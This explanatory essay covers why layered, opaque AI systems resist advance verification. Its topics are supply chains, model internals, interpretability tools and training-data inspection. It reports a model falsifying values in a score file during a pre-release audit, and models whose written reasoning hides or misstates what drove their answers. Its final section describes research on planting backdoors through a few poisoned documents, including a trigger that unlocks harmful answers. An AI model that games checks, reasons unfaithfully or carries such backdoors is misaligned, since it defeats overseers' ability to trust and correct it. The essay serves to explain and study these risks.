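# Why the behaviour of layered, opaque AI systems is hard to predict and verify in advance

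## What would it mean to guarantee how an AI system will behave?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform tasks such as answering questions, assessing loan applications or writing software. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Companies and public bodies that release AI systems often promise that the systems will behave reliably and responsibly. The value of such a promise depends on exactly what it predicts and on whether the people who rely on it can check it before the system is used.

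A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusted repeatedly while processing examples. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can have hundreds of billions of weights. A foundation model is a large trained model that serves as the basis for many different products. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Most customers never have them and instead use the model through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets their software send requests to the maker's computers and receive answers. The provider makes the model, the integrator builds it into a product, and the deployer puts the product to use, though one company may fill all three roles.

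*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. "Component" can cover anything that shapes what the system does, including the training data, the written instructions (the "prompt"), a chip or an outside service. Components form layers, each depending on the one below and usually built by different people. The same document defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans towards a goal, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the term has no widely accepted definition.

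### Three strengths of prediction

Predictability is how well a given person can say beforehand what a system will do. The person might predict the exact words or action that will follow a given input. A weaker prediction is how often the system will err over many uses. The person might also predict a bound, meaning that the system will never do a certain thing, whatever the input.

Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website to handle refunds. The staff cannot predict exactly what it will tell the next customer, but they know from a month of records that about 2 answers in 100 misstate the refund policy, so they can predict how often it will make that mistake. They also know that the chatbot cannot pay out more than £50, because a separate, ordinary payment program refuses larger sums. That limit would hold even if the staff had no idea how often the chatbot erred. However, it covers only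 money, and it depends on the payment program working correctly.

Even a very low error rate does not guarantee that no error will occur. If a chatbot promises something absurd in one conversation out of 10,000, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one such promise in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. At 10,000 conversations a day, the chance is about 63% each day. Being able to predict individual outputs exactly is not enough either. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, anyone with a copy can learn its answer to a question by running it first, but they may still not know how often it would go wrong over a year of questions.

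Designers can also be confident about an outcome without being able to foresee the steps. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have entered a good move for every position, and if they had tried, the program would have played no better than they did. They gave up predicting its moves and could justifiably be confident only that the moves would tend towards winning positions. This is easy in chess because the rules define winning completely, but few social tasks have such a definition.

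Systems with the same average performance can also differ greatly in how well a user can predict whether they will succeed on a particular occasion. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an expected performance of 62.5%. The success of one depends on how winding the road is, and that of another on how foggy the weather is, so a passenger can check the route or the weather before deciding whether to get in. For two of the six, success follows no simple pattern in either condition, if it follows one at all.

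People who build software tend to want more than good average performance. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and does nothing it should not. The second requirement is a bound that covers a very wide range of behaviour. One practitioner, who called AI a "genius junior engineer", wanted constant human checking because its outputs are not reliably predictable.

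### Predictable to whom?

The shop's staff can predict the system's behaviour fairly well from their month of records. The same system is hardly predictable to the customer, who has only one conversation and so cannot estimate even the error rate.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured such a gap in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026). They showed 1,250 people social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the ranking. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy averaged 85% when the ranking followed a concept that people readily think of, can hold in mind as one idea, and would apply much as the algorithm did, and 54% when any of these conditions failed.

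The complexity of the program did not determine how well participants could predict it. They did well with a deep-learning model that ranked posts by severe toxicity, but poorly, at no more than about 60%, with a rule that ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation. Whoever wrote the comma rule could have worked out every ranking by hand. So a system can be simple and wholly predictable to its maker but still hard for its users to predict.

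An accuracy of 85% is only a frequency, so it puts no limit on what happens in the remaining cases. And 8% of the participants scored 80% or better with a largely or wholly mistaken idea of the rule. This is possible because features such as likes and retweets tend to rise together, and these participants' predictions would fail if that link broke. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) deals instead with how far users *feel* able to predict a system, a feeling they can have even when they can't predict it.

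### Checking before use and correcting afterwards

A guarantee needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification captures what people need in the real setting.

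A system can meet its specification without doing what its users need. If developers train a chatbot to say things that users approve of, it may learn to pander to each user's opinions. It would then meet a specification based on approval, even if it didn't give users the accurate answers they needed. For general-purpose models, even writing the full specification is a problem because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, there is no single task to specify.

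A system is verifiable if a party that does not simply trust its maker can carry out such checks. A provider may verify its model carefully and still give outsiders no way to confirm this.

Assurance is the process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and it draws on both verification and validation. Ex ante assurance is justified confidence, reached before a system is used, that it will behave within stated limits. Without justification, such confidence resembles that of an engineer imagined by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who has no idea how an airplane will fly, whether by flapping its wings or by inflating itself with helium, but insists that the design is very safe. They suggest that a procedure that never declares an unsafe system safe would separate such a claim from wishful thinking. A full guarantee would be a bound on the system's behaviour that such a procedure had established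 before release. According to the Singapore document, quantitative methods cannot yet support strong assurances for the most capable current systems.

Guaranteeing how a system will behave is different from correcting it afterwards. A deployer can monitor a system, switch it off, repair it or compensate the people it harmed. These measures may be worthwhile, and they can prevent a failure from happening again. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel. Explaining that failure does not show that anyone could have foreseen it. The difference matters more when the stakes are higher, because some harms cannot be undone.

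### Opacity

A system is opaque to someone who cannot know or understand the things about it that matter for a judgement. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gave a widely used definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. For a computation, the relevant elements are roughly the steps that affect whether the result deserves belief. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, which perform too many computations, too quickly, for any person or group to examine every one.

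On this definition, a machine is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time. Humphreys notes that new mathematics could remove the opacity, for example if scientists found a direct solution to equations they now have to simulate. The definition is also strict, since a single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which suits practical purposes better. An inspector who knows most of what matters about a system is in a much better position than one who knows nothing, though the process is opaque to both in Humphreys's sense.

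Humphreys's general definition leaves open *why* X does not know. The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity according to their source:

- deliberate secrecy on the part of companies or states;
- technical illiteracy, where a person lacks the skill to understand what is there to see;
- the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms themselves, together with the scale at which they have to run to be useful.

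A person refused credit by a bank could face all three forms of opacity at once. The bank keeps its scoring method confidential, the applicant could not read the code if the bank published it, and the bank's own engineers may be unable to trace the refusal through the model. Burrell argues that recognising which form is present is key to finding a remedy. An order to disclose counters secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for the applicant's lack of skill, but neither does much about a model that experts cannot follow either.

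The forms are less distinct in practice. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, observe that a person with all the necessary skill may still be unable to understand a model because it has so many connections. They also explain why this matters so much for bounds. An opaque threat-detection system might flag an unarmed person. If a guard checks the video before anything happens, the error does no damage. If the same system steers an autonomous weapon, its users would have to restrict it in advance, and they cannot write restrictions against mistakes they do not know it could make.

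Strategic secrecy is the deliberate withholding of information about a system for commercial, legal, security or political reasons. It can hide a part that would be easy to understand, like the comma rule. The two sources of opacity can also be mistaken for each other. The University of Oxford's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* warns that organisations cite complexity or confidentiality sometimes truthfully and sometimes to avoid accountability. The immediate effect is the same for the person who needs assurance. Any part of a system or its development that this person cannot inspect, whatever the reason, is a zone of non-transparency. Black-box access only lets a person send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access lets them examine the internals, though they may still not understand them.

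### Why ethics asks for predictability

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that good results are not enough, at least when an algorithm takes over work with a social dimension. The algorithm inherits the social requirements on that work, including that it be predictable to the people it governs. They compare this to *stare decisis*, the legal principle that judges follow precedent where they can. People sign contracts because they know roughly how a court would enforce them, and a large part of the law's purpose is to provide an environment stable enough for people to plan their lives. This is a reason to follow precedent even though it may look to an engineer like a refusal to improve.

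By the same reasoning, a mortgage applicant needs to know what the bank's algorithm takes into account, so that they can decide whether to save towards a deposit or correct a record. The engineers' ability to forecast the algorithm's approval rate does not give the applicant that information.

A predictable system can still be unjust, as a bank that openly refused everyone from one district would be. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore list predictability alongside other requirements, including transparency and clear responsibility. Human judges and loan officers do not meet the standard perfectly either. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also accept that a very general AI might be unpredictable in its specific behaviour even if its programmers did everything right. This is in some tension with requiring predictability, but less so if we distinguish between stronger and weaker kinds of prediction. A borrower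 needs to know that the bank will never refuse a loan on grounds of race, but not how the bank will word its letter. The ethical argument mostly requires rules and bounds on behaviour, which a record of good average performance cannot provide.

### The claim under examination

The argument that opacity weakens promises about AI can now be set out in steps.

1. An AI system in use consists of many layers, from chips and data up to the finished product, which different organisations make.
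2. Some parts of these layers are too complex for anyone to interpret, and their owners keep other parts secret. Both conditions create zones of non-transparency for the people who need assurance.
3. Justified confidence, before release, that the whole system will stay within stated limits requires evidence about what lies in those zones.
4. Those people therefore have less assurance before release than the promises made to them suggest.

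The conclusion is that AI systems are unpredictable to some degree. They are not wholly unpredictable, since participants in the feed-ranking experiment predicted a deep-learning model's behaviour well without seeing any of its workings.

Most of the dispute concerns the third step. A critic can answer that people trust many things whose insides they have never examined, and philosophers of science have long argued over whether users must know how an instrument works before relying on its readings. If evidence from outside is good enough, the hidden zones may not matter much. How good it is depends partly on the strength of the prediction. Records of past use can support an estimate of how often a system errs, provided that the system and its surroundings stay much the same. Unless a component that people can inspect enforces it, a bound is harder to support from outside, because one unobserved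 case can break it. The payment program enforces the shop's £50 ceiling, so an auditor could confirm the limit by examining that program and the chatbot's access to it, without opening the model.

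## What layers make up an AI system, and who can see each of them?

The argument that opacity weakens promises about AI begins with the claim that an AI system in use has many layers, made by different organisations. Even a modest public service can have many layers. Suppose a city's housing office gives its caseworkers an assistant that answers questions about housing-benefit claims. The city hired an integrator to build it. The integrator combined a foundation model, which it reaches through the provider's API, with a search of the city's guidance documents, some written instructions and a safety filter. The integrator runs its own software on computers rented from a cloud host.

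### Following one question through the system

One day a caseworker tells the assistant that a claimant's adult son has moved back home, and asks whether this reduces the benefit.

1. A small trained model, known as an embedding model, turns the question into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search software compares this list with the lists for passages of the city's guidance and picks the closest matches.
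2. The integrator's software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the passages and the question.
3. The software sends the prompt to the provider's model. The provider may add instructions of its own before the model produces a draft answer.
4. The safety filter checks the draft and blocks it, alters it or lets it through.
5. The caseworker reads the answer and decides the claim.

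The claimant later receives a letter with the decision and sees nothing else.

Some public bodies already run systems much like this. Leeds City Council's *Money Information Centre Chatbot*, an official record from June 2025, describes a pilot chatbot that points residents to help with debt, benefits and housing. An outside company, Kainos, developed it and wrote its system prompts. It runs on Amazon's cloud and uses a language model from the AI company Anthropic and an embedding model from Amazon. In tests, 83% of its answers scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality.

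The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a similar record, *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025. It covers a national chatbot that searches roughly 700,000 passages of government guidance. The language model also comes from Anthropic. The government does not train it, but monitors it for changes that could affect the chatbot. The record's "model architecture" entry contains only a link to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

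The layers of the housing-benefit assistant look like this:

| Layer | Who controls it | Who can inspect it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computers | Cloud host | The host; the integrator sees its own settings and logs | The host; the integrator can change its own settings |
| Shared software libraries | Many outside developers | Anyone, where the code is open | Their developers; the integrator chooses which versions to install |
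| Training data | Provider and its data suppliers | The provider, at least in part | The provider, but the model changes only if it trains again |
| Model weights | Provider | The provider, though it cannot read the model's behaviour from them | The provider |
| Provider's rules and instructions | Provider | The provider; others see what it publishes | The provider |
| Integrator's prompt | Integrator | The integrator; the city only if the contract allows it | The integrator |
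| Document search | Integrator (the search) and city (the documents) | Each sees its own part | The integrator, by altering the ranking; the city, by editing a document |
| Safety filter | Integrator, or a company that sells filters | The integrator sees the settings, but perhaps not the workings of a filter it bought | The integrator or the seller |
| Decision on the claim | City | The city; the claimant sees the letter | The caseworker, or a colleague on review |

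The city can fully inspect only its own documents and decisions. The integrator sees more, but works within limits the provider sets. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains OpenAI's published rules for its models, says that neither developers nor users can override certain hard rules. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the company shows API customers only a summary of this reasoning, for what it says are safety reasons.

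Contracts can also prevent the company that trained a model from seeing how it is used. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud host, offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection* explains that it copies a provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees neither the customers' prompts nor the answers. For some models, however, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps both for up to 30 days and may review them, because the provider requires human review. If the housing office used such a service, the company that trained the model could not see a wrong answer, although the cloud host, which did not train the model, might. Removing this barrier would reduce the claimant's privacy.

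Different observers may count different numbers of layers in an AI system. Microsoft tells its cloud customers to think of three (the platform, the application and its use) and generally assigns security responsibilities to whoever performs the task. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that a content moderation service may look like one component from outside. Someone with internal access would find a model, several filters and queues of cases awaiting human review. An outsider may therefore not know how many components to ask about.

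### The scale of a real system

Shared software libraries take up one row of the table but can contain an enormous amount of code. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a set of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They listed the jobs that software does in building and running an AI system, such as managing training runs or storing documents for search, and used a language model to suggest projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, showed that someone used it in a working service. They measured a specific released version of each project.

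This left 48 projects. Cesarano and Monperrus then traced their dependencies, which are the code packages each project needs and the packages those need in turn. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and the full set comes to 11,508 packages when indirect ones are included. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and their dependencies add another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. For every line in the projects a builder chose, nearly four more came in through dependencies. Someone reading one line per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 54 years to read all of it.

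Code that an integrator didn't knowingly choose can still do damage. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a corrupted release of LiteLLM, a library that connects software to language models. The release stole cloud credentials and other keys. An integrator could have installed that release without having heard of the dependency.

Cesarano and Monperrus chose the projects to be representative, so the count is not an estimate for any one product. The city's assistant, for example, would use only some of them. In other respects the count is too low. It leaves out the private code of the provider and the cloud host, indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects, and connections that appear only while a program runs, such as its reliance on the software that operates the chips. Lines of code also do not measure the trained models or their data.

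The organisations are hard to count too. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and searched the web for their deals and partnerships, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 actors, or 4,520 after removing those that rarely appeared. In one chain, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed every detail they looked at in 45, and could no longer check the sources of four others. Public documents omit private deals, so the city could not rely on such a map to find everyone who supplies its suppliers. Many agent products rely on just three families of models, so the chains also converge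 in places.

### Written parts and trained parts

People can inspect even millions of lines of code by dividing them up, searching them with tools and comparing each version with the last. Cesarano and Monperrus call such written parts of a system symbolic and distinguish them from trained parts. An inspector can work out what a script or settings file does by reading its explicit instructions, but a model's weights contain no such instructions, and inspecting them is not enough to reveal how the model will behave.

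If the integrator edits one line of its search settings, a colleague can see which line changed and what the change does. If the provider retrains the model, comparing the old and new weights might show billions of small differences, but no one could tell from them which answers about housing benefit would change.

### What a hash proves

Suppose the integrator switched to a model whose weights anyone can download. The integrator could check the file with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one digit of the file would almost certainly change the hash. If the result matched the hash the maker published, the integrator could be confident that nobody had altered the file in transit.

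For ordinary software, a hash can also help show how a file was made. Some programs have reproducible builds, so anyone who uses the same source code and tools gets an identical program. An independent party can rebuild the program and compare hashes. A mismatch can be a sign that someone tampered with one of the copies.

This does not work for trained models, because running the same training twice produces different weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that work in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences build up over millions of training steps.

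If an attacker broke into the maker's computers and planted a hidden flaw during training, an inspector who repeated the training on clean computers would get a different hash. But the hash would differ even without an attack, so the mismatch would not prove tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the verifiability gap. A signed statement about how the maker trained the model does not solve the problem, because an attacker who controls the training computers can obtain a valid signature for a corrupted model.

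They propose to shrink the gap by using ordinary hashes for the repeatable steps, such as preparing the data, and special methods only for the training run itself. One such method uses secure hardware to attest to what it ran, but it does not yet work at the scale of the largest training runs. The city and the integrator cannot do even the simple hash check on the city's actual assistant, because they never hold the model file. The provider may also replace the model without telling them.

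### Tracing a model's ancestry

Cesarano and Monperrus also describe a traceability gap, which concerns everything that went into a model and everything others later made from it. Developers can fine-tune an existing model on new data, train a small model to imitate a larger one, or average the weights of several models. A model may therefore have several parents, each with ancestors of its own. Existing formats for recording how software was made do not handle this ancestry.

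In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion pairs of images and text. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and other models. The group's report recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but nobody could list them all. Although the dataset was public, no software linked it to the models built from it, and there was no record of who had used it or what other people had then built on the results.

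Secrecy makes tracing harder still. Providers may have data licences that forbid disclosure, regard their training methods as trade secrets, or fear that disclosure will lead to lawsuits. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that dependence on proprietary services can prevent a trace from going beyond a single company. They found no standard way to audit a whole chain.

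### How effects add up

Even if each organisation fully understood its own part, they might not be able to foresee what the parts would do together. Neumann and Singh use the term *cascade* for the way components affect one another and their effects accumulate. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database supplies recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress.

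Something similar could happen in the housing office. The city uploads a consultation paper about a proposed rule. The integrator's search ranks recent documents higher, so the paper appears above the guidance in force. The integrator's prompt calls for short answers, and the model's answer leaves out the word "proposed". The filter checks for abusive language and personal data, and finds neither. The caseworker gets a clear but wrong answer, although no component has broken down. Preferring recent documents is a reasonable design choice. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the team behind the national chatbot added a ranking layer partly to bring up more current content.

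The city knows the paper is only a consultation, but doesn't know how the search ranks it. The integrator knows the ranking, but may not know which rules are in force. The provider sees at most a request and an answer that seems to fit it. Each can plausibly blame another, a problem Hopkins and colleagues call diffused responsibility.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation that uses a system. Suppliers may withhold it, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. They may not know they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from an interaction between components and appear only once the system is in use. Ending secrecy would address the first problem, but would not by itself reveal risks that nobody knows about.

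People are also part of the cascade. Caddy, for example, is an assistant for people who advise on matters such as benefits and housing. An article from the Socio-Legal Studies Association (SLSA) describes it as an arrangement of people, documents, prompts and records, with effects that no single component can explain.

Neumann and Singh's chatbot is a thought experiment, but *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from tests that a hidden layer can change results. The researchers told six commercial language models something about the user, such as their religion or political views, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. They then asked each model to describe various groups of people and to rank cases for help in 40 scenarios.

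For five of the six models, stating the user's identity outright in the system prompt had a larger effect on how negatively the model described other groups than stating it in the user's message. The placement also affected rankings in a scenario about organ transplants, where one model put a patient third when the identity was in the user's message and second when it was in the system prompt. The answer a caseworker receives might likewise depend on where the integrator's software places the claimant's details, and the caseworker cannot see that placement. Cesarano and Monperrus class prompts as written parts, but this experiment suggests that reading a prompt is not enough to know its effect.

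The experiment did not fully isolate the effect of position, because in at least some conditions the system prompt also told the model to stay true to the user's identity, while the user's message did not. That wording may explain part of the difference. The models tested are now several generations old. The researchers also did not test a full cascade, because they could not see or alter the providers' own system prompts.

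### What open weights would change

If the integrator used a model with published weights, it could keep its own copy and prevent the model from changing. An auditor could study the model's internals and see the probability it assigned to each possible next word without the provider's permission.

But the weights do not show how the provider made them, and publishing them does not make them readable. The model that answers the caseworker may also differ from the published file. Operators often store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which can change some answers, and the altered model may keep the original's name. The software around an open model can also remain closed, as Neumann and Singh point out. The city would still not see the integrator's prompt, the search ranking or the filter's settings. Because these are mostly written parts, the city could learn a good deal by requiring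 their disclosure in the contract, even if the model stayed closed.

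## Why can nobody read a trained model's behaviour from its contents?

Suppose the housing office's integrator did switch to a model with published weights. Its engineers could run the model on any question they chose, but there are far too many to try them all. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens. So the engineers could not say what the model will never do without understanding how its weights produce its behaviour.

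### How training sets the numbers

Developers usually start with random weights and a large collection of text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then calculates a penalty, typically −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The penalty is 0 if the model was certain and right, and it grows as p falls. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, and adjusts all the weights accordingly:

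new weight = old weight − η × (change in penalty per unit change in weight)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The software repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or on scores for its answers, so that it behaves like an assistant.

Nobody writes a rule about housing benefit. If the model correctly answers the caseworker's question about the adult son, it does so because weights with that effect also did well in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The penalty also doesn't favour weights that people can understand. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal methods, and the training software would score them equally.

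### Why a number has no single meaning

While it processes a prompt, a model calculates new numbers, called activations, in a series of stages. Many of them come from units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from the stage before. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that a typical neuron performs several seemingly unrelated functions. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts cannot each have their own neuron. An engineer looking for the part of the model that deals with pensions, for example, may therefore not find a neuron that deals only with them.

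A toy model with only two activations could still represent three concepts:

- rent: (1, 0)
- pension: (−0.5, 0.87)
- disability: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first activation is −0.5, the prompt might concern a pension or a disability, and only the second activation distinguishes the two. The first activation helps represent all three concepts, and the second helps represent two of them. If all three occur at once, their values add up to (0, 0), the same as if none had. The arrangement works well enough as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

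A real model may have thousands of activations at each stage, and it does not come with a list of the concepts they represent. The weights are even harder to interpret, because each one passes on a mixture of concepts.

### Recovering the mechanism

Interpretability researchers try to reconstruct the missing list. One common tool is a feature dictionary, which they build by training a second, simpler network on the model's activations. It learns to write each set of activations x as a sum:

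x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. Training penalises both inaccurate sums and sums that use many features, so only a few of what may be millions of features are active at once. Researchers then look at the passages of text that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".

Labelling features does not explain how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method, developed by researchers at Anthropic, for studying this. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They trained a replacement model with 30 million features to imitate the original's neurons. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another, removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

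In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Since the graph described the replacement model, they also tested the original by suppressing its Texas features and activating California features instead, and it answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that skipped the Texas step, so even this simple answer had more than one cause.

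The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The graphs also did not explain the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens. Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. The housing assistant's prompt, with its instructions and passages of guidance, could contain thousands of words.

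Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, reduced the labour by having a language model group the features. For 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, the groups included the intermediate step. However, the researchers knew which step to look for, and an auditor often would not. *ADAG* (2026) cites a finding that circuits of ordinary neurons are about as sparse as circuits of learned features, so feature dictionaries may also be less necessary than researchers thought.

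Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another tool, the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token later. To build it, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations h at each stage would affect the final activations, and averaged this effect, ∂h_final/∂h, over 1,000 prompts. The lens turns the activations at a stage into a ranked list of words. When Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

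The patterns the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds that the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and that its readings are largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Evidently, the model also held information about the language somewhere the swap did not affect.

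Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn a language model's activations into ordinary sentences. In an example from Anthropic, the sentences indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end a line with "rabbit" before it wrote the line. Such descriptions are easy to read but can be wrong, and researchers have no independent record of the model's concepts to check them against.

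All these tools are better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed values into a score file it was falsifying. If the word had not appeared, the auditors could have concluded very little. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method finds no problems, that is only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined. For example, finding no circuit for deception among the strongest 10% of connections does not show that the model has none.

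The computing required is another obstacle. Barez and colleagues note that building a replacement for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and they consider it infeasible for the largest models. Careful explanations can also turn out to be incomplete. One team explained how small networks had learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as the rotations of a shape. A second team found gaps in that explanation and offered another, and a third team found both incomplete.

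### Written reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than tracing circuits. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in an average of 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

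Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. They estimated the rate of such reasoning at 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

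Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on one measure and badly on the other. The second method detects unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to a contradiction, so a model consistently swayed by the same hidden factor would pass. Neither figure measures trustworthiness in general, and newer models may score differently.

Using circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues also directly observed a mismatch between a model's written steps and its internal computation. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer to find an intermediate value that would lead to it, but its written steps looked like a forward calculation of the answer.

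Written reasoning is probably more informative on problems that a model cannot solve without writing down intermediate results, because the later steps then depend on the text. The caseworker can also check the assistant's stated reasons against the guidance, whatever caused the answer. This check may establish that the answer is right, but it is a weaker basis for predicting the next one, since an unstated factor may have decided the case.

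### Inspecting the training data

An inspector who cannot read a model's weights also cannot determine how it will behave from its training data, even with full access. Providers seldom allow inspectors to examine that data.

One difficulty is that a tiny amount of data can have a large effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. They wrote documents that began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 of these documents.

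Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data worked at every model size, though 100 were not enough. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents sufficed. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-weight models. If the documents in that data averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250.

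A filter could catch gibberish fairly easily, but poisoned data need not be gibberish. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In another, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, while similar-looking phrases had little effect, so a tester would have to come across the right phrase to find the backdoor. Further training on clean data gradually weakened it. The researchers tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, so the number of documents needed to poison a model may not stay constant for the largest models.

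Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing from outside will reveal. For some simple kinds of network, they proved that even an inspector with the weights and the training data cannot feasibly detect such a backdoor.

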